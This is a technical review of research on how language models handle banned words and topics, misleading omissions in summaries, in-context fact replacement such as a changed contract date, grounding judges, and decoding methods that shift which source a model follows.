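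A score far below 50% also means that the secret has leaked. Under the stricter instruction, models wrote stories so far from the secret that the guesser consistently picked the other story, and anyone who knew this could reverse the guess. When told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at ninety miles an hour. Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but when the secret was "lighthouse" it chose a hospital waiting room.

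Under the stricter instruction, the guesser named the word in only 2 of 210 trials across all seven models, compared with 45 of 210 under "don't reveal". A guesser told to look for suspicious gaps did better than chance at choosing between stories only for Opus and Grok. Whether the instruction is good enough therefore depends on whether readers already have a candidate word in mind.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but one with 70 billion reached 84%. This seems to conflict with Kim's finding that larger models obey a word ban better, though the two tests may measure different abilities. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay better attention to the instruction and write more varied text, so a secret can influence more choices.

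Leaks also depended on the form of the text. Short jokes leaked nothing, since Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. A contract summary gives a model even less room to invent, so themes are probably not the main danger there, but arithmetic may be. If a summary omits the restocking fee but says that a customer who returns $100 boots gets $92 back, the reader can work out the fee. Holtzman and West didn't test leaks of this kind.

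### Avoiding the words but keeping the meaning

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using the most obvious related words, and others try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (*Don't Say It!*, 2026) transcribed 194 Italian cards and had two open models write descriptions of up to 30 words. The prompt banned each card's forbidden words and any word with the same root. The researchers also tried blocking the words during generation, either by ruling out related tokens in advance or by backing up whenever a forbidden word appeared.

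The table shows the percentage of descriptions that followed the rules of the game, including the rule against saying the target word.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2 | 97.4 | 72.2 |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5 | 92.3 | 82.5 |
| Forbidden words blocked as they appear | 96.4 | 87.1 | 82.0 |

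When the prompt didn't name the forbidden words, only 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions were valid, and only 24.7% of those GPT-OSS wrote without reasoning. Banning five tempting words in the prompt thus made both models much less likely to use them, possibly because a description leaves room to find other words.

Blocking tokens in advance is crude because it can also exclude common words. One card banned an Italian phrase that contains the words for "for" and "the", so the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the models output the target word itself, which neither the prompt nor the block had forbidden.

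A description can follow the rules and still fail to help the other players guess the target. People guessed the target from 23.4% of the descriptions written under a ban in the prompt and from 38.1% of those written with the banned words blocked. Candussio and colleagues think that an instructed model becomes too cautious and says too little. The percentages fit 15 correct guesses out of 64 and 24 out of 63, so the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are clearly lower than the 85% to 95% that people achieved with descriptions written by other people.

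### Training against pink elephants

The earliest of these studies, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), tried to solve the problem through training. It uses "pink elephant" for a topic that a chatbot must avoid and "grey elephant" for one it should discuss instead. For example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities might have to avoid discussing American ones.

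They had a language model write conversations in which the chatbot's last reply mentions the banned topic. The same model then criticised that reply and rewrote it without the topic. This gave 162,000 conversations, each with a bad reply and a better one. The researchers trained two chat models, OpenHermes 7B and 13B, to prefer the better reply, using direct preference optimization, a standard method. Because the banned topic varied between conversations, the models were supposed to learn to respect whatever ban a prompt contained.

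On conversations about topics that were not in the training data, the models mentioned the banned topic at these rates:

| Model | No ban | With ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, trained | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, trained | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, the ban had no useful effect on either OpenHermes model. Training halved how often they mentioned the banned topic and hardly changed their scores on general benchmarks. GPT-4 judged whether each response mentioned the topic, and agreed with two human readers on 98.5% and 94.5% of a sample. It had to count any direct or indirect mention as a failure, so it may have failed polite refusals that named the topic.

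Castricato and colleagues left open whether a model could avoid several things at once or a whole category. The Taboo study covers part of this question, since each card bans several words and their relatives. GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning complied 97.4% of the time. The seven models Holtzman and West tested never wrote the secret word. Now that literal mentions are much rarer, researchers have moved on to studying what a text reveals without the banned word.

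### Omissions that mislead

A model can also leave something out without being asked, and the result may look perfectly faithful. Suppose an invented report on a drug trial contains five facts:

1. The trial involved 400 adults with back pain.
2. Pain scores fell by 30% on the drug.
3. They fell by 10% on a placebo.
4. The most common side effect was a mild headache.
5. Eight people on the drug developed liver damage, and nobody on the placebo did.

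A model summarises it as follows: "In a trial of 400 adults with back pain, pain fell by 30% on the drug and 10% on a placebo. The most common side effect was a mild headache."

A program that checks each claim against the report will find all four supported and score the summary 100%. But a reader would conclude that the drug is safe, and the sentence about headaches, though true, makes the summary more misleading.

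Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, argues that a faithful text needs both precision and coverage, and that such checks measure only precision. Precision is the share of a text's claims that the source supports, while coverage is the share of the relevant facts in the source that the text states correctly. A model can therefore reach 100% precision by making a single claim that the source supports and leaving out everything else.

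Measuring coverage requires a complete list of relevant facts. Santillana therefore used Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can derive every pit stop, tyre change and result that an explanation of race strategy should mention. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of six models, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts and came last when the two measures were combined. In English, it covered 0.84 of them and came first.

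When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, coverage rose for two of them, but the average fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

In the drug example, coverage is four facts out of five, or 80%. This score shows that something is missing, but a summary that reported the liver damage and omitted the headaches would also score 80%. To tell the two summaries apart, a checker has to know which facts matter.

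Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, built such a checker for hospital records. They cite a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions but only 5 unsupported statements. Their system learned from 5,000 past hospital stays which sentences clinicians tend to carry over from a patient's notes into their own summaries. For a new stay, it picks the 100 sentences a clinician would most likely include. A language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and the system reports any that are missing.

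Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 hospital stays. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that prompted a language model to judge importance. But a checker trained on past summaries will tend to miss anything that clinicians habitually leave out.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) tests whether a summary depends on a fact chosen in advance by changing that fact in the source and measuring whether the summary becomes less likely given the altered text. For the summary above, changing eight cases of liver damage to none should make little difference to that likelihood, which would suggest that the summary doesn't depend on that fact. The signal held up on four open models but varied with the wording of the source.

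A simpler way to check the drug summary is to write the important questions in advance, such as "Did anyone suffer serious harm?", and answer them once from the report and once from the summary. The omission matters if a question can be answered only from the report, or if the two answers differ.

If the user had told the model to leave out the liver damage, the same summary would follow the instruction and be fully supported by the report. It would still mislead readers just as badly, because it implies that the report contains no serious findings. A line such as "This summary does not cover all safety findings" would correct that impression without disclosing the finding. A summary that leaves out a patient's name needs no such line, because the name doesn't affect anyone's view of the drug. An omission checker must account for the omissions the user requested, or it will flag them as errors.

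### Remedies for banned content

If the model doesn't need the banned passage, a developer can remove it from the prompt. Otherwise, the usual advice is to say what the model should write instead. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends stating the desired result first and using prohibitions only for hard limits, such as not exposing private data.

Two studies provide some evidence that models follow prohibitions less often than direct instructions. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), a study of instruction files for programming agents, this was true in two of four combinations of tool and model. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), Zhan, Hu and colleagues asked for answers of an exact length in several ways. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

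However, the negative wording may not be the main cause. In a follow-up with nine models, a positive sentence that put the number near the end scored 36.7%, almost as low as the "avoid" version at 33.8%. Zhan and colleagues also tested word counts rather than banned content. Their results support writing short, direct instructions more than they support never writing "do not".

Naming an alternative topic has had mixed results. Castricato and colleagues' prompts always named one, and the untrained OpenHermes models still didn't obey. Holtzman and West told models to focus on a decoy word instead of the secret. With Llama 4, the guesser's success on the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, close to chance, while the decoy leaked at 71%. The decoy helped less with Opus and DeepSeek and didn't redirect Sonnet. A decoy protects the secret only by leaking in its place, so the developer needs a harmless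 one.

Rana suggests not naming the target, for instance by banning all cities instead of Paris. This is untested, and Rana expects it to help only when the mention itself triggers the word. A wider ban also removes content that the user wanted to keep. For a summary, it may work better to list what to include, with an instruction such as "State the time limit, the condition of the boots and the return address", which doesn't mention the fee. The model could still add the fee from the page, so the output needs checking.

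The most reliable way to keep out an exact word is to filter the output with a program that retries whenever it finds the word. If every attempt had a 44% chance of failing, as at the highest pressure in Rana's test, three attempts in a row would all fail about 9% of the time (0.44³). In practice, some prompts fail almost every time and others almost never, so retries help less than this calculation suggests, and the program needs a fallback such as a fixed reply.

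A word filter can't catch a paraphrase or a refund figure that reveals the fee. A second model, given the banned fact, can judge whether a reader could infer it from the output, much like the guesser in Holtzman and West's test. If the filter deletes a sentence from a summary, the omission check should run on the shortened version, because the deletion may have removed a finding that readers needed.

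## Telling a model to replace a fact

Suppose a user gives a model a contract dated 12 March, with payment due 30 days later. The contract also records that the buyer inspected the goods on 12 March. The user writes, "Treat the contract date as 19 March and don't comment on the change", and asks when payment is due. The new contract date moves the deadline from 11 April to 18 April.

To obey fully, the model has to use the new date, move the deadline with it, leave the inspection on 12 March, and keep to the new date for the rest of the conversation. It can fail in several ways:

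| Failure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Keeps the old date | "The contract is dated 12 March, so payment is due on 11 April." |
| Changes the date but not the deadline | "With a contract date of 19 March, payment is due on 11 April." |
| Corrects the user against instructions | "Payment is due on 18 April, but the contract is actually dated 12 March." |
| Returns to the old date later | The model first gives 18 April. Asked to schedule a reminder three days before the deadline, it picks 8 April instead of 15 April. |

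A test that asks only for the contract date would miss the stale deadline. A program that searches the reply for "18 April" would pass a reply that includes the unwanted correction, as Kim's mid-sized models did on *Titanic*. A tester would see the model return to the old date only by asking more questions.

Researchers call this kind of change knowledge editing. Some methods alter the model's weights, while in-context knowledge editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights alone. Most of this research replaces facts that the model learned in training, such as where a museum is. The model didn't learn the contract's date in training, but the old date is still in the prompt, perhaps several times, so results from one case may not carry over to the other.

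### Changing one fact without changing its neighbours

In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) used 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false changes to facts, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. For each edit, they asked about the changed fact directly and in paraphrase. They also asked about neighbouring facts that shared the old answer but should not change, such as the location of another museum in Paris.

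The table shows how often the models gave the desired answer a higher probability than the other answer. The desired answer is the new one for the first two questions and the old one for neighbouring facts.

| Model and prompt | Direct question | Reworded question | Neighbouring fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6B), no edit | 16.2% | 15.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-J, new fact stated | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
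| GPT-J, new fact and 32 examples | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| OPT (175B), no edit | 12.6% | 14.3% | 86.9% |
| OPT, new fact stated | 99.6% | 94.1% | 32.3% |
| OPT, new fact and 32 examples | 100% | 98.8% | 85.1% |

Stating the new fact was enough to change the direct answer, but it also wrongly changed most of the neighbouring answers. The equivalent error in the contract would be to move the inspection to 19 March.

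The 32 examples were worked edits of other facts. Some repeated the new fact, some applied it to a reworded question, and some showed an unrelated fact staying the same. Without the examples of unrelated facts, GPT-J's score on neighbours fell from 77.0% to 11.5%. Without the reworded questions, its score on neighbours rose to 83.4%, but its score on reworded questions fell from 95.2% to 73.8%. The reworded questions therefore helped the model apply an edit more widely, but also led it to change more facts that should have stayed the same.

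GPT-J and OPT are older than today's chat assistants and were trained only to continue text. A sentence about Rome may have made "Rome" a likely next word regardless of the question. Current assistants should be better at recognizing which questions a correction applies to.

The tension still exists in at least one newer model, Llama 3.2 3B. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program to choose the examples for each edit. An earlier system had rewarded its program only when the edit succeeded, so the program learned to discard the examples that protect neighbouring facts. Wang and colleagues added penalties for changed neighbours and for failures on reworded questions. This raised successful edits from 87.1% to 91.1% and preserved neighbours from 41.0% to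 63.4%, which still left more than a third of the neighbouring answers wrong. Success on reworded questions fell from 79.1% to 77.7%.

Users are unlikely to write 32 examples just to change the date of a contract. They can more easily say what should stay the same, for instance by adding "the inspection stays on 12 March". This seems likely to help, though neither study tested it.

### What follows from the new fact

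*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) counts an edit as successful if the model's output changes from the old answer to the new one. By that standard, an edit succeeds if the model gives the contract date as 19 March, even if it then gives 11 April as the deadline.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether a model's answers reflect the consequences of an edit. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" has to change too. Other questions take up to four reasoning steps and involve up to four edits. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, and the answer changes from Emeryville,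 where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

Methods that changed the model's weights did badly on multi-step questions. After editing with one such method, MEMIT, GPT-J could state 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the multi-step questions correctly. Before the edits, when the original answers counted as correct, it answered 40.5% correctly. Asking the edited model to write out its reasoning raised its score only to 11.8%.

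Zhong and colleagues then left the weights alone and kept the edits as a list of sentences. Their method, MeLLo, would handle the contract like this:

1. The model splits off a first question: what is the date of the contract?
2. It gives a provisional answer, 12 March.
3. A search program finds the most relevant edit, which gives the date as 19 March.
4. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer. It does, so the model switches to 19 March.
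5. The model moves on to the next question, which date is 30 days later, and arrives at 18 April.

With GPT-3.5, MeLLo answered 52.1% of the counterfactual questions correctly when the list held the edits for one question, and 30.9% when it held the edits for 3,000. On a separate set of real changes, such as new heads of government, it scored 91.1% with the edits for one question and 85.5% with the edits for 1,868 questions. This doesn't prove that true edits are easier to apply than false ones, because the questions about real changes involve one edit each and mostly two steps, and Zhong and colleagues used a different version of GPT-3.5 for them.

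Scores on this benchmark also depend on how researchers clean it. Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000-question set in September 2024 because some edits conflicted, and *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) removes logically invalid edits before using it. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the edits to test whether training on altered facts makes models follow instructions better.

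In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) used six tests to examine different consequences of an edit. They stated each edit in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". One edit, for example, gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the scores of GPT-3, the largest model they tested, as a range over three sets of edits.

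| What the model must do | Example | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw logical consequences | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | 31–69% |
| Use facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | 83–100% |
| Reach the edit through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records change | 66–91% |
| Recognise another name | The edit also holds for Prince Roger Nelson | 100% |
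| Keep other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister | 100% |
| Leave other facts alone | Prince's mother stays the same | 73–100% |

GPT-3's average scores over the six tests ranged from 78% to 90%, but it failed on logical consequences more often than these averages suggest. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Cohen and colleagues kept only the test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand and the edits that had worked on the direct question.

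GPT-3 declined to answer 49% of a sample of 100 questions asking for a logical consequence, compared with 28% for LLaMA 7B. For the contract, this would mean a reply such as "The new deadline is unknown". That is safer than giving 11 April, but the user still doesn't get the deadline, even though it can be worked out from the contract.

The words "Imagine that" present the edit as an assumption rather than news. IfQA, another dataset from 2023, contains questions based on such assumptions, such as what the time difference between Los Angeles and Paris would be if Los Angeles were on the American east coast. No document states the answer, so the model has to work out which facts the assumption changes and which it can still look up.

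More recent work often edits the source itself. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains models to reason from a separate store of facts. After the researchers changed facts in the store, these models did substantially better on multi-step questions than Search-R1, a model trained to reason with a search engine. Editing the store is like correcting the date in the contract file before the model reads it, so the model never has to choose between two dates. It also avoids most of the failures in the first table, provided that the edit doesn't change the inspection date too, as find-and-replace would.

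These studies don't cover the frontier models of 2026, and Jeripity Venkata's test, which did, included only questions about the changed fact itself. A current reasoning model will probably add 30 days to a date correctly. Mistakes seem more likely in a long contract where many dates depend on the first one, or where the text also states the result, as in "30 days after the contract date (11 April)". If the deadline is stated like this, the user should say whether it moves too, because the parties may have agreed on 11 April for some other reason.

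### Whether the old fact comes back

An edit in the prompt doesn't erase the old fact. Zheng and colleagues measured how often an edit cut the old answer's probability by more than half. This happened for 99.3% of edits with ROME, a method that changes the weights, but for only 64.1% when they just stated the new fact and 50.5% when they added the examples. In *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024), researchers reversed more than 80% of in-context edits in several models by adding specially tuned tokens that make the model disregard the edit. The old facts are therefore still available, but the result doesn't mean that they return by themselves, since an ordinary user couldn't type those tokens.

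Zheng and colleagues consider this an advantage, since a model that is told of a new president should still be able to say who held the office in 2017. Likewise, if the user later asks what date is printed on the signed contract, the right answer is 12 March. But the model should not use the old date in answers that depend on the user's assumption, such as the deadline or the reminder.

These experiments put the edit in the same prompt as the question, so they don't show whether a model still follows it ten messages later. A model may be less likely to follow the edit if it has already stated the old fact, since most of the models Jeripity Venkata tested adopted a false sentence less often when it contradicted their own previous message. For example, if the user asked for the deadline before changing the date, the model's answer of "11 April" is already in the conversation. Starting a new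 conversation removes that answer. Otherwise, the developer's software can repeat the correction with every request, much as MeLLo looks up the edit at every step.

To test whether a model goes back to the old date, a tester can change the date, ask several unrelated questions, and then ask for something that depends on the deadline without mentioning it. The reminder works well for this because a model that has gone back will give 8 April.

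### Answering and then changing the answer: KCIF

Moving a deadline involves finding a value and then changing it. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) tested a related combination on multiple-choice questions from five standard benchmarks. They told models to work out the answer and then make a simple change to it, such as printing it in capitals, spelling it backwards or, if it was a number, adding one. Other instructions were about the wrong options, such as sorting them. A program checked whether each reply exactly matched the expected text.

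The table shows results for some of the models. The baseline is the score when the model only had to give the letter of the correct option.

| Model | Baseline | Add one to a numeric answer | Average loss over all categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81% | 56% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83% | 42% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 38% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 40% | 53% |
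| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 28% | 68% |

The losses are relative to the baseline, so GPT-4o's 36% means its accuracy fell from 81% to about 52%. Murthy and colleagues put the loss for large and frontier models at 40 to 50%, but three of the five largest models in the table fall outside that range. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B may be too low, since the losses listed for its individual categories average about 49%.

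A model may fail to combine two easy steps even if it can do each of them alone, so a tester can't assume that a model will give 18 April for the contract just because it can read a date and add 30 days. The models also did worse when an instruction didn't apply, such as one to add 1 to an answer that was a word. Frontier models lost 10 to 15% on most instructions of this kind. This resembles the way editing one fact can disturb a neighbouring fact.

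But in KCIF, models only had to change their final answer, not reason from a premise that contradicted a document, so it doesn't test replacement. A model could do the same with the contract by calculating 11 April from the original date of 12 March, then adding seven days to get 18 April. Exact matching also counts formatting slips as failures, and spelling a word backwards is hard for models because they process tokens instead of letters.

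The study also used old models. It came out at a conference in May 2026, but its frontier models date from 2024, as does an earlier version with the same headline figures. Murthy and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, but didn't test any of the later models trained specifically for long reasoning. The 40 to 50% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a current model would get the contract wrong.

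### When a judge can't see the correction

Developers often check replies with a grounding judge, a language model that decides whether the supplied source supports each claim. Suppose the judge sees only the contract. It adds 30 days to 12 March and marks "Payment is due on 18 April" as unsupported. The system then records a hallucination, although the model did what the user asked. A model that answered 11 April would get a perfect score, so a developer who used these scores to choose between the two would pick the one that ignores the user's instruction.

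The solution is to give the judge both the contract and the user's correction, and to state that the new date replaces the old one for this task. Without that statement, the evidence contains two contract dates, and a judge could accept a deadline based on either. The table shows the verdicts a careful judge should reach.

| Claim in the reply | Contract only | Contract and correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
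| Payment is due on 11 April. | supported | contradicted |
| Payment is due on 18 April. | contradicted | supported |
| If the contract date is 19 March, payment is due on 18 April. | supported | supported |
| The signed contract bears the date 19 March. | contradicted | contradicted |

The conditional sentence passes in both cases because the 30-day clause supports it whatever the real date is. A developer who can't change the judge could therefore ask the model to state the assumption in its answer. But this breaks the user's request not to comment on the change, so it suits internal reports better than a finished letter.

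The last claim fails in both columns because it is about the signed document, which the user's correction doesn't change. A judge that treats the correction as another fact about the contract will get this claim wrong. The judge's prompt should describe the correction as the user's assumption, for example: "For calculations, the user wants the contract date treated as 19 March. The signed copy is dated 12 March."

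Sometimes the judge shouldn't receive the correction. If the task is to tell the other party what the signed contract requires, the answer depends only on the contract, and 18 April is an error unless both parties have agreed to the change. The judge also shouldn't receive a correction the user had no authority to make, such as the shoe shop customer's claim that the return limit is 60 days. A judge that accepted that claim as evidence would approve a refund the shop never offered. The developer also shouldn't add a correction that came from a retrieved web page or from a user who was only asking, as in "Wasn't it 19 March?"

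If the developer doesn't know in advance which case applies, the judge can check each reply against both the contract as written and the contract with the correction. A reply that gives 18 April fails the first check but passes the second, so it is recorded as a requested change, while a reply that gives 25 April fails both and is recorded as an error.

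## Changing which source a model follows without retraining

If a fair test shows that a model keeps following the wrong source, a developer can reword the prompt, remove text from it, shift the probabilities from which the model picks each token, or change the model's internal state while it runs. None of these requires retraining. The table lists them from the easiest to the most intrusive.

| Change | What the developer needs | Extra work for each answer |
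| --- | --- | --- |
| Reword the prompt or add examples | Control of the prompt | A longer prompt to process |
| Remove or edit a passage | Control of the prompt | None, or another call to choose passages |
| Context-aware decoding | The model's score for each possible token | A second run without the passage |
| Proxy models | The same scores and two small trained models | Two runs of a small model |
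| Internal steering | Access to the model's internal state | Almost none, once someone has found what to change |

A developer who uses a model through a company's API can usually make only the first two changes.

### Wording, examples and speakers

Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a rule that is already clear may not change much. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage helped their models follow it, but no position in the prompt was best in every test.

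Adding worked examples to the prompt can be more effective than an instruction alone. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, ten solved examples at the start of the prompt raised the pair accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from below 73% with the instruction alone to about 88%. Fine-tuning on 2,048 examples brought it to about 90%. But the ten examples came from the same collection as the test questions, and the model did much worse on questions that needed another step of reasoning.

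The researchers also tried writing the rule as a number, with "Context weight: 0" for memory and "Context weight: 1" for the passage. A model fine-tuned on rules written as ordinary sentences did badly when the rule was a number, but one fine-tuned on the numbers did well with sentences. A developer who invents a compact code for source rules therefore can't assume that the model will follow it.

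Another approach changes the question so that the conflict disappears. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) presented the passage as a person's statement and asked for that person's view. For example, a prompt might state that, according to Bob, the capital of France is London, then ask what the capital is in Bob's opinion. "London" is a correct answer because the question is about Bob's opinion. The paper reported that this wording and worked examples containing false facts were the most effective prompts it tried.

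That result is now mainly of historical interest, because most of the models in Jeripity Venkata's 2026 test adopted a bare false sentence without such help. Naming a speaker may still be useful for passages that models resist, such as the one about a dance party on Phobos. The method suits a report on what a source claims better than a reply to a customer, who wants to know the return limit, not someone's opinion of it. It also can't be used to make a model ignore the passage, since it gives the model no reason to do so.

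### Earlier replies that break the rule

A model can fail to follow a clear instruction when later turns in the conversation set a different pattern. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) gave 13 models a simple instruction, followed by up to 50 replies that went against it, which they had written themselves and presented as the assistant's. In one case, the user asked for "USA" as the answer to every question, but each of these replies was "EU". They then asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

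Five of their 16 instructions required a fixed output, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". Eight required a full response, such as translating each question into Russian when the earlier replies were in French. The other three were follow-up tests. The table shows average compliance for some of the models over 12 conversation lengths, from 1 contrary reply to 50.

| Model | Fixed output | Full response |
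| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

Compliance ranged from 1% to 99% for fixed outputs, and from 4% (Hermes 4 70B) to 70% (Llama 3.3) for full responses. A single contrary reply reduced four models' compliance to 50% or less on fixed outputs. The model with the lowest score has 235 billion parameters, so large size didn't prevent the drop.

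The follow-up tests, on three models, suggest that full responses held up better because the output varied. When the models had to classify each question in one word, they gave way about as easily as with fixed outputs, even though they had to read the question. When they ignored the question and wrote a few sentences about random animals or places, they resisted at least as well as with the other full responses. Varied output may help because a model can't simply copy its previous reply.

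The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the fixed output was true or friendly, such as "I love being helpful", and 6% of the time when it was false or hostile. Models may therefore follow an instruction to treat a false statement as true less often than the averages suggest.

Reasoning before the answer helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. GPT-5.2's score rose to 64% on fixed outputs and 92% on full responses. Hermes 4's rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on full responses. Reasoning didn't remove the problem, though. In one case, Hermes 4 wrote that the user wanted "USA" and that it would give that answer from now on, then answered "EU". In another, it wrote that the user must have meant French all along.

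Asking a model whether it will comply is a poor safeguard. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but followed it 93% of the time. Asking also changed behaviour, in different directions for different models. Compliance on fixed outputs rose from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet.

None of these instructions concerned documents, and real conversations rarely contain 50 identical mistakes. Still, if a shop's model answers once from memory, that reply stays in the conversation, and the model may later follow its example instead of the rule. The developer's software can delete or correct such a reply before it sends the conversation back to the model. Repeating the rule may also help, but Camassa and Shiller gave the instruction only once, at the start, so their results don't show how much.

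### Deleting the passage instead of asking the model to ignore it

Deleting a passage ends its influence on the answer, provided that no earlier reply repeats its content.

In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a useless passage can affect a model. They paired questions from Natural Questions with paragraphs that were not supposed to answer them, taken from the same Wikipedia pages as the right paragraphs. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct kept its closed-book answer, the one it gave without any paragraph, on only 31% of these questions.

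One of the methods in CUB automates the deletion. The model first judges whether the passage is relevant to the question and, if it isn't, keeps its closed-book answer. Otherwise, the model answers with the passage, checks whether the answer is faithful to it, and revises the answer if necessary. With this method, Qwen kept its closed-book answer on 73% of the questions with irrelevant paragraphs.

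But a model that filters passages by relevance may discard the ones that matter most. Hagström and colleagues found that models often labelled a passage irrelevant because it contradicted what they had learned in training, even when the prompt told them to disregard that knowledge. On CounterFact, where each passage is a single sentence and the conflicting ones are false, the procedure lowered the share of Qwen's answers that followed a conflicting sentence from 26% to 12%. If a shop has just changed its return limit, such a filter could remove the update and leave the model with the old figure. A rule based on a document's date or origin would avoid this, because it doesn't depend on what the model learned in training.

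Some tasks require a model to use part of a passage's content without deferring to it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity* gives the example of a user who asks for the main argument of an opinion article and then for criticisms of it, which should come from the model's own knowledge. For the second request, a developer can give the model only the summary from its first answer instead of the article. The model then sees the argument it has to criticise without the article's confident tone and supporting detail.

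Editing is the better choice if only one detail is unwanted, such as the restocking fee on the returns page. The program has to find every mention, including any worked example that reveals the fee, and leave the text coherent, because models often don't follow a passage that still contains clues to the original. The developer should keep the original so a judge can check what the edit changed.

Deleting an unwanted passage from the prompt should come before any change to the model, because it needs no special access and its effect is easy to understand. Deletion doesn't help when the model has to use the passage but relies on it too little.

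### Context-aware decoding

In that case, the developer can adjust the passage's influence while the model is choosing each token. Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024), runs the model twice at each step, once with the passage and once without. The method combines the raw scores (logits) from the two runs:

*p = softmax[(1 + α) · logits with context − α · logits without context]*

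Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. α sets the strength of the adjustment, and at α = 0 the model behaves as usual. The formula can also be written as the logits with context plus α times the difference the context made. A positive α increases that difference and a negative one reduces it.

Suppose a prompt includes a passage in which London is the capital of France, and the only possible answers are London and Paris. London has a logit of 2 with the passage and 0 without it, while Paris has 1 with the passage and 3 without it. At α = 0.5, London's score is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 3, and Paris's is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.

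| α | London's score | Paris's score | Probability of London |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 95% |

At α = −1, the logits with the passage drop out, leaving the closed-book answer. Deleting the passage gives the same result with one fewer model run. Values between −1 and 0 are more interesting because they let the passage influence the answer without deciding it.

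The method can only amplify an effect that the passage already has. Suppose the passage has little effect, so that Paris leads London by 2 with the passage and by 2.1 without it. London's probability with the passage is then 11.9%, and setting α to 0.5 raises it only to 12.5%.

Irrelevant passages cause the opposite problem. They also shift the logits, and a positive α amplifies that shift even though the passage has nothing to do with the question. Two later variants therefore adjust the strength for each case. COIECD tries to detect whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory and intervenes selectively. ACD combines the two runs using a weight that depends on how uncertain each one is.

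### Steering with proxy models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, take the correction from two smaller models instead. They fine-tune one to follow the passage and the other to follow its memory. The large model stays as it is. At each step, all three models process the same question and passage, and the method adds the difference between the small models to the large model's scores:

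*p = softmax[large model + α · (passage follower − memory follower)]*

A positive α moves the large model towards the passage, and a negative α moves it towards its memory. In the example of the stubborn model, Paris leads by 2. If the difference between the small models favours London by 3, setting α = 1 puts London ahead by 1 and raises its probability from 12% to 73%.

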